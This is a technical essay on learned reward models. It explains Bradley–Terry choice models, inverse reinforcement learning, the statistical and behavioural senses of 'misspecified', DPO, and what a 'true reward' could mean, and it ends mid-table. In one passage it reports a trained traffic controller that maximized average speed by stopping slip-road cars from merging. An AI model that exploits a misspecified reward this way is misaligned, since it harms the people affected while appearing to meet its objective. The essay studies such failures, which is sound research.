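# What it means for a learned reward model to be well specified

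## How a reward is learned from human choices, and the two questions to ask of it

A reward model is a learned function that scores an answer, an action or a sequence of events. Developers fit it to records of human choices, then use its scores to train or steer an AI system. They do this because people can often recognize good work without being able to write down a rule for it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot scrambling an egg. It is unclear how to define success as a function of the robot's sensor readings, but most people could watch two attempts and pick the better one.

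Researchers mean two different things when they call a reward model well specified or misspecified. In statistics, a model is well specified if it contains the truth about the process that produced the data. In writing on AI safety, a reward is usually called well specified if a system that pursues it does what the system's designers wanted. A reward model can pass either test and fail the other, and arguments about whether reward learning is a safe way to build AI depend on which test the writer has in mind.

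### From choices to a trained system

Similar methods existed earlier, but Christiano and colleagues scaled the approach up to deep neural networks. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or a program playing an Atari game, and picked the clip they liked better. A neural network learned to predict their picks. Meanwhile, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, which improves behaviour by trial and error, adjusted the robot or program to earn more of the predicted reward, and the contractors compared new clips of the improved behaviour. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of human time.

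For language models, people compare texts instead of clips. A person reads a prompt and two candidate answers and marks the better one, and the developers collect many such choices. This practice is still in use. Anthropic's 2026 system card for the model Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among the jobs of its crowd workers. But human choices are no longer the only source of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes two others, automatic checks (such as whether a program runs or a sum matches the known solution) and rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that a language model scores one by one. The question about behaviour still applies to automatic checks, but the statistical question hardly arises because they involve no theory of how people choose.

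A *reward* is a number r(x, y) assigned to an answer y to a prompt x. A *policy* is the rule or trained system that produces answers or actions. A language model's policy assigns a probability π(y | x) to each possible answer. The *expected return* of a policy is the average reward it receives. When a system acts over many steps, the return is the sum of the rewards at each step, usually with later rewards counting less: G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The expected return is then the average of G over everything that might happen under the policy.

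Suppose a prompt has two possible answers. Answer P is entirely correct but rather curt, so it scores 1 for correctness and 0 for pleasantness. Answer Q contains a slip but is charming, so it scores 0.8 for correctness and 1 for pleasantness. The designers care only about correctness, so the *intended reward*, the scoring they want a policy to pursue, is 1 for P and 0.8 for Q. A policy that gives P seven times in ten and Q otherwise has an expected return of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94. A policy that always gives P earns 1, the maximum.

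No developer observes the intended reward directly. What they have is choices, and to get from choices back to a reward they need a *choice model*, an assumption about how a person's reward shows up in what the person picks. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the probability of preferring one answer to another depend on the difference between their rewards:

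Pr(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(y) − r(y′)]))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the two rewards are equal. For P and Q, the difference in intended reward is 0.2, so the probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.2)) ≈ 0.55. A person who judged by correctness alone and chose in this noisy way would therefore pick the worse answer about 45% of the time. A difference of 1 gives 0.73 and a difference of 5 gives 0.993. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to predict how often the stronger player wins. Adding 10 to both rewards changes none of the probabilities, so comparisons can never determine the zero point of a reward.

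Fitting runs the formula backwards. Suppose 100 people compare P and Q, and 55 choose P. The method of maximum likelihood picks the difference in reward that makes this record most probable, and that is the one for which the formula returns exactly 0.55, namely ln(55/45) ≈ 0.20. With a large language model the principle is the same and the scale is different. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write out the standard version: a network with adjustable parameters scores every prompt and answer, and training lowers the sum, over all recorded comparisons, of

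log(1 + exp(−[r(x, chosen answer) − r(x, rejected answer)])).

The sum is small when the network scores the chosen answers well above the rejected ones. People compare only a small fraction of the answers a language model might give, so the network has to extrapolate most of the scores that matter later.

The logistic curve is an assumption that developers can change. In their experiments, Christiano and colleagues assumed that the person answers at random 10% of the time, because human raters make mistakes at some constant rate however obvious the right choice is. Under that choice model, the probability of picking the better clip never exceeds 0.95, whereas under plain Bradley–Terry it can approach 1.

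In the last step the developers adjust the policy to raise its average score. Usually they also charge it for drifting away from the policy they began with, π₀, and so maximize

average of r(x, y) − λ × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another and λ sets the price of drift. The ideal solution has a simple form: multiply each answer's starting probability by exp(r/λ), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. If the starting policy gives P and Q equally often and the learned rewards are 1 and 0.8, then λ = 1 yields P 55% of the time, λ = 0.1 yields it 88% of the time, and λ = 0.01 practically always. A cheap enough drift turns a slight preference into a near-certainty. Halpern and colleagues point out that it does the same for errors: had the fitted reward put Q ahead by 0.2, the policy at λ = 0.1 would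 give the wrong answer 88% of the time.

### Learning from what people do

Comparisons are one kind of evidence about what someone wants, and ordinary behaviour is another. *Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to work out a reward from behaviour, such as the reward that would explain a few months of a driver's routes. It is called inverse because reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for good behaviour.

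This too takes a choice model, which the literature on the subject calls a behavioural model. The earliest work supposed that people act optimally. People plainly make mistakes, so a common replacement is noisy optimality, or *Boltzmann rationality*. Write v(s, a) for the value of action a in situation s, meaning the highest expected return still open to the person after taking it. A Boltzmann-rational person takes action a with probability

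exp(β v(s, a)) / Σ exp(β v(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all the available actions a′. The number β says how reliably the person does the better thing. If two routes are worth 10 and 9 to the driver, β = 1 has the driver take the better one 73% of the time and β = 3 has it at 95%. At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss, and as β grows without limit the mistakes vanish.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list three standard behavioural models: optimality, Boltzmann rationality, and a model related to Boltzmann rationality in which the person gives up some reward to keep their behaviour varied. Newer work still uses these models. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies a person who is still finding out what they like. In one of its two models, the person is Boltzmann-rational with respect to a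 running estimate of the reward, and this estimate becomes more accurate over time. The paper has to add the improving estimate as a separate assumption because the Boltzmann formula describes only a failure to pick the best option and doesn't include learning.

With two options and β = 1, the Boltzmann formula is the Bradley–Terry formula. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) builds on this to treat every piece of evidence as a noisily rational choice from some set. The set has two members for a comparison, and for a demonstration it contains every course of action the person could have taken. The same two questions therefore apply to a chatbot's reward model and to a reward inferred from driving.

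### The two questions

*Does the model class contain the truth?* Fitting selects one member from a class of candidates, each of which predicts how often people will make each choice. An online statistics notebook, *Misspecification in Statistical Models* (2026), gives the textbook definition: a model is a family of probability distributions, and it is well specified if the family contains the distribution that generated the data, which the notebook describes as obviously rare. In reward learning the truth has two parts, the intended reward and the way people choose given that reward, and a class is *statistically well specified* if it contains both together. Otherwise it is misspecified, and even unlimited data will only lead to its best-fitting parameter, the member whose predictions are closest to how people actually choose. Suppose the candidates score an answer by some weight on correctness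 plus some weight on pleasantness, with a Bradley–Terry link. If people pick P 55% of the time because they judge only correctness, with logistic noise, the class contains the whole truth, at weights 1 and 0. Now suppose pleasantness sways them as much as correctness does, so they pick Q 69% of the time. The class reproduces that figure perfectly at weights 1 and 1, but the reward with those weights is not the intended one. Such a class has the weaker property of being *correct about choices*.

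*Does optimizing the result give the intended behaviour?* This question concerns both the fitted reward and how developers use it. A learned reward is *adequate for decisions* if optimizing it, by a stated method in a stated environment, gives behaviour close enough to the intended behaviour. The natural measure of closeness is regret, the amount of intended reward lost. A misspecified reward can still be adequate. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) writes such a reward as a blend, α times the true quality plus (1 − α) times a spurious feature that the preference data favoured. Let correctness be the true quality and pleasantness the spurious feature. At α = 0.9 the blend scores P at 0.90 and Q at 0.82, so a system that always gives the top-scoring answer gives P, as intended. At α = 0.8 the scores are 0.80 and 0.84, so the same system gives Q. The system's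 answer switches at α = 5/6, although nothing unusual happens to the statistics at that value.

### One word, several uses

When statisticians ask whether a model is well specified, they are asking the first question, and Skalse and Abate follow them. They write g for the true link from a person's reward to the observed behaviour, and f for the link that the learning algorithm assumes. If f and g differ, f is misspecified; otherwise it is correctly specified. This definition does not depend on how the learned reward will perform, which they address afterwards by asking how much misspecification a method can tolerate. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an earlier paper in the same line of work, refers to the statistical literature for the term. Halpern and colleagues also say "correctly specified", for a Bradley–Terry model whose formula matches the real choice probabilities.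 Their condition concerns only choices, and leaves open whether the reward in the formula is one that anybody intends.

The term "reward misspecification", common in AI safety, belongs with the second question, though writers define it differently. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, say they know of no earlier work that defines it clearly, and give a strict definition in which a reward is misspecified if some policy that is optimal for it violates the user's expectations. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call a reward misspecified when it fails to rank outputs as the true objective does. If P and Q are the only answers, the blend at α = 0.9 is not misspecified by either of these definitions, but it is by the one in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*.

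Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, call a reward "misspecified" if it differs from the true one, which risks a bad outcome but does not always cause one. They built nine such rewards into simulations of road traffic, epidemic policy, blood-sugar control and an Atari game, and trained systems of increasing capability on them. In five of the nine, the true reward fell as capability increased. One traffic controller was trained to maximize average speed, though the aim was short commutes. Once its network was large enough, it learned to stop cars on the slip road from merging at all, which sped up highway traffic but left those cars waiting. In the Atari game, a reward for surviving without shooting did no such harm, because more capable players survived longer and picked up points on the way.

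A single article can use both senses. Skalse and Abate define misspecification as an error in the model of the human, but they also describe the work of Pan and colleagues as being about misspecified reward functions. These uses are consistent, since "misspecified" describes the human model in one case and the reward function in the other, but a reader who misses the difference will mistake a result about one for a result about the other. *Failure Modes of Learning Reward Models for LLMs and other Sequence Models*, a 2023 workshop paper, separates the two senses by listing "model misspecification" as one way for a reward model to fail, alongside ambiguous preferences and rewards that generalize badly.

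The confusion arises partly because reward learning draws on two research traditions. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) describes an inference culture, which aims to understand the world, and a control culture, which aims to act in it. An econometrician's goal is to recover people's preferences from data, and the best policy is a by-product. An engineer typically takes the objective as given and wants a policy that works. Econometricians also use the word "model" to mean a set of falsifiable restrictions on the data, while engineers use it to mean a simulator.

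"Well specified" also has an everyday sense, in which a reward is well specified if somebody can state it exactly, like the score in a video game. Christiano and colleagues use this sense when they open their paper by remarking that reinforcement learning had so far succeeded mostly where there was a "well-specified reward function". A reward can be well specified in this sense without any model of human choice, and it can still be the wrong thing to maximize.

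## What it takes for the statistical model to contain the truth

### A condition on rewards and choices together

Andrews, Chen and Tecchio (2025), in *The purpose of an estimator is what it does*, use a definition from econometrics that makes exact what it means for a class to contain the intended reward and the way people choose together. For them a model is a set of pairs, and each pair joins a value of the quantity of interest to a distribution of data that could go with it. In reward learning the quantity of interest is a reward r and the data are choices. A pair then has the form (r, D), where D gives the frequency of each possible choice. A set R of candidate rewards and a choice model f, which turns a reward into choice frequencies, define the class

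M = {(r, f(r)) : r in R}.

Let r* be the intended reward and D* the actual frequencies of people's choices. The class is statistically well specified if M contains the pair (r*, D*), which requires R to contain r* and f to map r* to D*. It is correct about choices if M pairs D* with some reward, whether or not that reward is r*. Rewards that differ only by a constant count as the same.

Andrews and colleagues use slightly different terms, calling a model "econometrically misspecified" when it lacks the true pair and "statistically misspecified" only when it lacks even the true distribution of the data. They also point out that a model can be correctly specified even if the theory behind it is false. If raters pick answer P 55% of the time for reasons unrelated to logistic noise, a Bradley–Terry class can still contain the truth, because only the frequencies have to match. The definition does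 require r* to have a definite value outside the model. Andrews and colleagues doubt that preference parameters tied to one particular formula have such a value, and it is disputed whether an intended reward does.

A model class can contain both the intended reward r* and the raters' choice distribution D* without r* producing D*. Suppose answer P is correct but curt, scoring 1 for correctness and 0 for pleasantness, while answer Q is charming but contains a slip, scoring 0.8 and 1. If raters give pleasantness half the weight of correctness, they value P at 1 and Q at 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, so with logistic noise they pick Q 57% of the time. A Bradley–Terry class that allows every weighting of the two qualities reproduces their choices exactly at weights 1 and ½, on this pair and every other. The class also contains the intended weights, 1 and 0, but under those weights P would win 55% of the time.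 Fitting the class to the raters' choices therefore yields a reward that ranks Q above P.

More choices of the same kind cannot reveal this error, because the fitted model predicts them as well as any model could. A high score on held-out comparisons is therefore evidence that a reward model predicts choices accurately, but it doesn't show whether the reward is the intended one.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) describes a family of such cases. In its model, the log odds of a choice (the logarithm of the probability that one answer wins divided by the probability that it loses) equal a default plus an attention factor times the difference in reward, where "reward" means the evaluation a person would reach after taking in everything relevant. Suppose attention is the same for all pairs, and the default comes from a bonus attached to each answer, such as a liking for familiar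 formats or for brevity. Bradley–Terry then fits perfectly, and the fitted reward is the real reward times the attention factor, plus the bonus. It reverses the order of two answers whenever the bonus favors the worse one by more than the attention factor times the difference in reward. This happens with P and Q, where the bonus for charm is 0.5 and the difference in correctness is 0.2.

A developer could make the class well specified by adding a taste for pleasantness to the choice model, separate from the reward. The class would then contain the true pair of reward and choice model. But it would also contain other pairs that produce the same choice frequencies, so those frequencies would not identify the reward.

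A class can also contain the intended reward but be unable to match the raters' choices. Suppose three answers have intended rewards of 4, 2 and 0, and raters follow Bradley–Terry except that they pick at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed. Each answer then beats the one just below it 84% of the time, and the top answer beats the bottom one 93% of the time. Under plain Bradley–Terry, the two 84% rates would imply that the top answer beats the bottom one 97% of the time, so no reward fits all three rates. But if each pair appears equally often, the best-fitting reward still puts the answers in the right order. In the example of P and Q, by contrast, the class matched the choices but got the ranking wrong.

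### What fitting converges to

Classical statistics showed that maximum likelihood finds the truth if the model contains it. Building on work by Robert Berk and Peter Huber, White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, studied the case where the model does not contain the truth. The estimate still converges as data accumulate, but in White's words it "may or may not be consistent for particular parameters of interest".

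The argument is short, and Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), a set of lecture notes, gives it in a few lines. Maximum likelihood maximizes the average log-probability of the observed data, which with unlimited data approaches

a constant − KL(D* ‖ f(r)),

where the constant depends only on how people choose. Maximizing the average therefore means minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the model's. The minimizer is the best-fitting parameter, also called the pseudo-true parameter, and statisticians speak of projecting the truth onto the model. For a single choice that people make with probability p and the model predicts with probability q, the divergence is

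p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which is zero when q = p and positive otherwise.

Suppose a developer who cares only about correctness allows only rewards of the form w × correctness, with w at least 0. The intended reward is w = 1. The raters are still swayed by charm and pick Q 57% of the time. At w = 1 the model predicts 45% for Q, and the divergence is 0.031. At w = 0 it predicts 50%, and the divergence falls to 0.011. Every positive w gives a larger divergence than w = 0, so with unlimited comparisons of P and Q the estimate converges to w = 0, which gives right and wrong answers the same score. The class contains the intended reward, but the estimate moves away from it because the choice model is wrong.

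Two later results adapt White's theory to this kind of data. A Bradley–Terry model describes which answer in a given pair wins, but not how the pair was chosen. Vuong, in *Misspecification and Conditional Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, extended the theory to such conditional models. Monfort, Trognon and Gourieroux (1984), in *Pseudo Maximum Likelihood Methods*, found the exact condition under which a wrong likelihood still recovers the parameters that govern averages. This is useful for data such as incomes, where a model may get the average right and the spread wrong. It helps less with comparisons, because the average of a single yes-or-no choice determines its whole distribution, so a model that predicts the wrong win rate also gets the rest of the distribution wrong.

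The best-fitting, or pseudo-true, parameter predicts choices best but may not be a good basis for action. In *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026) ask when a Bayesian who knows the distribution of the data perfectly, but suspects the model is wrong, should act as if the pseudo-true value were the true one. In a linear setting with more equations than unknowns, they find this reasonable if the Bayesian was sure beforehand that the misspecification was negligible. Small changes to those prior beliefs undo the result. The paper does not study reward models, but developers who optimize a fitted reward also act as if the best-fitting parameter were the true one.

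### When Bradley–Terry can fit the choices

A Bradley–Terry model gives each answer one number, and that restricts the win rates it can produce. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, state the restriction as a condition on ratios. There must be a positive strength h(x, y) for each answer y to a prompt x such that, for any two answers that people compare,

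(frequency of y beating y′) / (frequency of y′ beating y) = h(x, y) / h(x, y′).

The reward is then the logarithm of the strength. Xing states the same restriction as a requirement that the log odds add up to zero around any closed loop of comparisons.

If people prefer answer A to B 55% of the time, A to C 55% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time, no reward fits their choices under Bradley–Terry. The odds are 1.22 for A over B and 7.33 for B over C, so the odds for A over C would have to be 1.22 × 7.33 = 8.96, or 90% rather than 55%. Yet the preferences are transitive, since A beats both B and C, and B beats C. Such figures could arise if, in Xing's terms, attention differs from pair to pair. For example, A may be the best answer but take effort to appreciate, while C is a version of B with a mistake that stands out when a rater sees the two side by side.

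The restriction applies only when the comparisons form a loop. If there are only two answers, or if people compare A with B and B with C but never A with C, Bradley–Terry can match any win rates strictly between 0 and 1. Preference datasets often contain a single pair of answers for each prompt. Such data could never contradict Bradley–Terry if the network could score every answer independently. A contradiction can appear only because the network gives similar scores to similar answers across different prompts.

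Pukdee and colleagues also describe a way of collecting data that guarantees a fit. If, for each prompt, the winning answer comes from one distribution p₊ and the losing answer comes independently from another distribution p₋, then Bradley–Terry holds exactly, with reward

r(x, y) = log(p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x)).

Conversely, any win rates that Bradley–Terry can fit match those of some dataset built this way. Developers can satisfy the condition on purpose by having a strong language model write all the "winners" and a weak one all the "losers". The model is then correct about the labels, whatever the developers intend. If the strong model gives a certain charming answer 30% of the time and the weak model gives it 10% of the time, the reward of that answer is ln 3 ≈ 1.1, whether or not charm is worth anything. Independence fails badly when someone edits each loser to produce the winner, and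 Pukdee and colleagues advise being suspicious of Bradley–Terry for such data.

Real votes show a small misfit. Xing tested whether a single score per model could explain the results on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two language models. After dropping ties and rarely compared pairs, 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models remained. Loops accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log odds. In simulations where Bradley–Terry was true, chance produced 2.5% on average and reached the observed level less than 1% of the time (p = 0.008). The best scores lost about 0.0034 bits of information per vote, and part of that was sampling noise. In the case of A, B and C, with each pair equally common, the loss is about 0.06 bits, or about 18 times as much. The Arena result weakens to p = 0.06 if ties count as half a win for each side. It also pools many prompts and voters,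 and pooling people who disagree can create loops even if each person's own ranking is consistent. The votes are therefore evidence against a single score per model, but they don't show that limited attention is the reason.

### What the loss measures, and an experiment

When Bradley–Terry cannot fit, training goes ahead anyway. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the usual training loss splits into two parts. Up to a fixed factor on the second part, it equals

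a constant + the average, over compared pairs, of KL(true win rate ‖ fitted win rate).

The constant reflects how unpredictable people's choices are, and no reward can reduce it. The average weights each pair by how often it appears in the data. White's projection therefore applies to win rates, and how developers sample pairs determines which win rates matter most.

A developer sees only the total loss. For A, B and C with equal sampling, that total is 0.623, of which 0.581 is the constant and 0.042 comes from the misfit. Raters who are slightly noisier but fit Bradley–Terry exactly could produce the same loss. To tell these cases apart, the developer needs repeated comparisons of the same pairs, which reveal the true win rates. A standard test would then usually detect a misfit of this size with about a hundred comparisons. The notebook *Misspecification in Statistical Models* recommends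 the number of observations needed to show that a model is false as a natural measure of how wrong it is.

To check the projection result, Pukdee and colleagues simulated two sets of preferences. Bradley–Terry could fit one exactly. They perturbed the other so that no reward could fit it exactly, but kept the best-fitting reward the same for both. They then trained networks on increasingly large samples from each set.

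| Comparisons | Error in reward, Bradley–Terry true | Error in reward, Bradley–Terry false | Error in win rates, Bradley–Terry true | Error in win rates, Bradley–Terry false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 6.9 points | 10.2 points |
| 8,192 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 4.3 points | 8.1 points |
| 131,072 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 2.8 points | 6.6 points |

The learned reward approached the best-fitting reward equally well in both settings, but at the largest sample the error in predicted win rates was still more than twice as large where Bradley–Terry was false. The experiment confirms that the estimate approaches the best-fitting reward. It could not test whether that reward is desirable, because the error in reward was measured against the best-fitting reward itself.

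### Dependence on the pairs in the data

If the loss weights each pair by its frequency, a model that cannot match every win rate has to trade them off, and a different mix of pairs will give a different reward. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, prove this for the case where both answers in each comparison come from the same policy. They first show that the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model always matches each answer's average win rate against that policy, even if it gets the individual win rates wrong. If it is wrong about some pair, y and y′, sampling y′ more often gives that pair more weight in y's average. The old reward then no longer reproduces the average, so the best-fitting reward has to change.

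In the case of A, B and C, the fitted model's ranking depends on how often each pair is compared. If all three pairs are equally common, the model has to reproduce the sum of each answer's win rates against the other two: 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10 for A, 0.45 + 0.88 = 1.33 for B, and 0.45 + 0.12 = 0.57 for C. A higher reward always means a higher sum, so B ranks first, although most people prefer A to B. If 90% of the comparisons are between A and B, and the rest are split evenly between the other two pairs, A ranks first.

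| | People's choices | Fit with equal sampling | Fit with 90% A–B pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 55% | 42% | 54% |
| A beats C | 55% | 68% | 73% |
| B beats C | 88% | 75% | 70% |
| Rewards of A, B and C | none fits | 0.76, 1.09, 0 | 1.00, 0.84, 0 |

The order switches when A–B pairs make up about 62% of the data. Ordinary training could cause this switch. Suppose a policy gives A and B equally often, and the developers draw both answers in each comparison from it. As long as C makes up more than about 13% of its answers, the best-fitting reward is higher for B. Once training has made C rarer than that, a reward model fitted to new comparisons gives A the higher reward, even though the raters' opinions haven't changed. Munos and colleagues conclude that developers who alternate between collecting comparisons and training have to relearn the reward in each round.

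They propose replacing the single score per answer with a network that takes both answers as input. This network can represent any win rates, and with unlimited data its predictions do not depend on how often each pair appears. They then train the policy so that no other policy beats it more than half the time, which here means always giving A.

Others keep the scores but define them independently of how the pairs are sampled. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026), a paper on ranking language models, first estimates the win rates by any method and then computes scores from them with a formula fixed in advance. One such formula is the Borda score, an answer's average win rate against all the others. Another projects the log odds onto Bradley–Terry scores with equal weight on every pair. For A, B and C, both formulas put B first, however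 unevenly the pairs are sampled. But someone still has to decide whether the formula expresses what they want. If A is the best answer and people merely find that hard to see, both formulas consistently rank the wrong answer first.

### Misspecification from the policy class

So far the trouble has come from the raters or from the Bradley–Terry formula. *Direct preference optimization*, or DPO, can introduce misspecification even if both are exactly right. DPO is a popular shortcut that trains the policy on comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. It runs the formula for the ideal policy under a price λ on drift backwards, so that any policy π is the ideal one for the reward

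r(x, y) = λ log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)),

up to a constant for each prompt. DPO puts this implied reward into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the policy until it predicts people's choices.

The step backwards assumes that the policy can take any form. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, point out that a real language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and answers, so its policies can imply only a small subset of all rewards. In the notation above, the limits on the policy shrink R. If the true reward lies outside this subset, DPO finds the reward within it whose predicted win rates are closest to the true ones, again weighting each pair by how often it appears.

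The example has three answers, best, middling and worst, with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The policy has one adjustable number θ and gives the three answers with probabilities proportional to e^(−θ), e^θ and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where each answer is equally likely and the average reward is 1. Any change that makes the middling answer more likely makes the best answer less likely. Suppose people choose exactly according to Bradley–Terry and the number of comparisons is unlimited, but almost all of them are between the middling answer and the worst. DPO matches the win rate on that pair by raising θ. The proof concerns a large penalty λ on drift, but the same formulas at λ = 1 give θ = 1. The policy then gives the middling answer 67% of the time and the best one only 9% of the time, and its average reward drops to 0.85. If almost all the comparisons are instead between the best answer and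 the middling one, DPO lowers θ and the average reward rises to 1.20.

Developers who first fit a separate, unrestricted reward model avoid this. With unlimited data, the rare comparisons are enough to recover the rewards 2, 1 and 0. Optimizing the same one-number policy against these rewards, again at λ = 1, gives the best answer about 66% of the time and an average reward of 1.42. Both methods use the same choices and the same choice model, but the separate reward model does better because its class contains the true reward.

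Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy called AuxDPO, which adds adjustable terms to the implied reward during training so that it can match the true reward. They trained the language model Llama 3.1 8B on a general preference dataset and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 25% before training, 27% after DPO and 39% after AuxDPO. When the training data came from MMLU-Pro itself, accuracy was 47% after DPO and 52% after AuxDPO. These gains fit the diagnosis but are indirect evidence for it, because the true reward in such a test is unknown and the added terms might help for other reasons.

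### What a well-specified model guarantees

If a class is statistically well specified, the fitted reward can converge to the intended one as data accumulate. Statisticians call this *consistency*, and it requires more than having the true pair in the class. The reward must also be identified, meaning that no other reward in the class gives the same choice probabilities. For a Bradley–Terry model that scores each answer separately, this requires the comparisons to link all the answers to a prompt, directly or through other answers. Training must also find the global minimum of the loss, which is not assured for a neural network, and the choices in the data must come from the process that the choice model describes. If a class is correct only about choices, the fitted win rates can converge to the true ones in the same way, but the fitted reward converges to whichever reward the class pairs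 with those win rates.

Even then, the guarantee covers only the kinds of comparison that appear in the data. Pukdee and colleagues prove that fitting recovers the win rates of almost every pair that people compare. For other answers, the accuracy of the learned reward depends on how the candidate rewards in R extrapolate. If R contains only weightings of correctness and pleasantness, comparisons among a few kinds of answer are enough to determine how the rest are scored. A very flexible network may match all the observed win rates and still score an unusual answer almost arbitrarily.

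Consistency also does not establish how much data is enough. Pukdee and colleagues show that learning the right order takes less data if the gaps in reward are large and if the comparisons connect well to the answers on which the reward will be used. They measured both properties in reward models trained on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets, and tested them on comparisons from one of the four, UltraFeedback. The model trained on UltraFeedback's own data ordered 82% of the test pairs correctly. The model trained on SHP, the dataset with the best connection to the test comparisons, came next with 78%, despite SHP having the smallest gaps. Models trained on two safety datasets, which had larger gaps but poorer connections, reached 74% and 75%. This pattern agrees with the theory, but four datasets are too few to support a general rule.

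Inattentive raters raise the amount of data needed much further. Suppose two answers differ in reward by 0.2, as P and Q do in correctness, and we only want to know which is better. Xing's lower bound implies that identifying the better answer 95% of the time takes at least 82 comparisons from fully attentive raters. If their attention is a tenth of that, the bound rises to about 8,100. If they are completely inattentive, their votes are random, so no number of comparisons is enough.

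## What "the true reward" could refer to

A class is statistically well specified only if it contains the intended reward, so that reward has to be defined independently of the model. In *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, Andrews and colleagues call a quantity well defined if it has a meaning that doesn't depend on the model being correct, such as the effect of an intervention. They add that a well-defined quantity may still be impossible to estimate. If the model may be wrong in any way at all, every value of the quantity is compatible with every distribution of data.

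"The true reward" may mean whatever produces a rater's choices, what the rater would endorse on reflection, what the designers intend, or some aggregate over many people. These differ in whether a model class could contain them and in how much raters' choices reveal about them.

### Hidden variables in a wrong model

When someone fits a straight line to data from a curve, the best slope depends on which stretch of the curve the data cover, and no slope is the true one. Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* contrasts this with a model that explains purchases by a hidden variable, the consumer's utility. The consumer's utility can have a true value even if the model is wrong, but the variable an economist labels "utility" does not necessarily represent it.

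Steinhardt's example is a model of drink purchases that leaves out the weather. Suppose a customer values a cold drink 2 units more than a hot one on warm days and 2 units less on cool days, and chooses with logistic noise. The model has a single number for the customer's taste for cold drinks. If 90% of the purchases are on warm days, the customer chooses the cold drink 80% of the time and the fitted number is 1.4. If 90% are on cool days, it is −1.4. An even mix gives 0, which looks like indifference, although the customer is never indifferent. The number has no true value because the customer has no single taste for cold drinks that holds in all weather. The customer does have a real preference, which a model that included temperature could represent.

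Steinhardt proposes calling a fitted value good if it predicts well across many situations that could have arisen, including ones created deliberately. The single number for cold drinks fails this test when the weather changes. Steinhardt admits that it is unclear how to train a model to pass, since nobody observes what would have happened in situations that didn't occur. Because the test is about predicting behaviour, a reward that includes charm will also pass if charm sways raters in the same way in every situation, even if the designers care only about correctness.

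### The quantity behind a rater's choices

A rater's choices are the most direct evidence about whatever evaluation produced them, and a model class can contain that evaluation if the rater has one. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) doubt that people have a ready-made scale for comparing options. On their account, people construct preferences from reasons and values when they have to choose. They judge the options by several concepts, such as honesty or beauty, weigh these judgements against each other as far as they can, and then decide.

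Sometimes a person can't weigh one option against another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone who must either stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a secure country without political freedom. This person may find neither option better and yet not find them equally good. A reward function can't represent this, because if neither of two numbers is larger, they are equal. The difference can show up in choices. Suppose the person chooses moving over staying half the time, and still does so half the time when the move comes with a slightly better job, but chooses moving with the better job over moving without it 90% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, the two even splits imply that all three options have the same reward, so the person should choose the move with the better job only 50% of the time.

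People who rate language model responses are often answering questions such as how well a response follows the instructions, rather than expressing their own wishes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore argue that the labels record judgements of how well a response meets a standard, and they reject the idea that reward learning recovers a "true reward function" from somebody's head.

### Separating reward from irrationality

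Even if a rater has a reward, we can infer it from their choices only by assuming a choice model. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a pair (p, R). R is a reward, and p is a *planner*, a function that turns any reward into behaviour and so includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour p(R). Any behaviour is compatible with any reward, because some planner produces that behaviour whatever the reward is. Even knowing exactly what a person would do in every situation therefore doesn't rule out any reward.

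Three decompositions always fit. In the rational one, the person gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what they do and 0 for anything else, and maximizes it. In the anti-rational one, both the reward and the planner have the opposite sign, so the person minimizes a reward that penalizes everything they do. In the indifferent one, the reward is zero everywhere and the behaviour is mere habit. The proof concerns people who always act the same way in the same situation, but the idea carries over to noisy choices. Take the raters who chose the charming answer Q over the correct answer P 57% of the time:

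| Reading | Reward of Q minus reward of P | How the raters choose | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with noise | 0.3 | They tend to pick the better answer | Q |
| Anti-rational | −0.3 | They tend to pick the worse answer | P |
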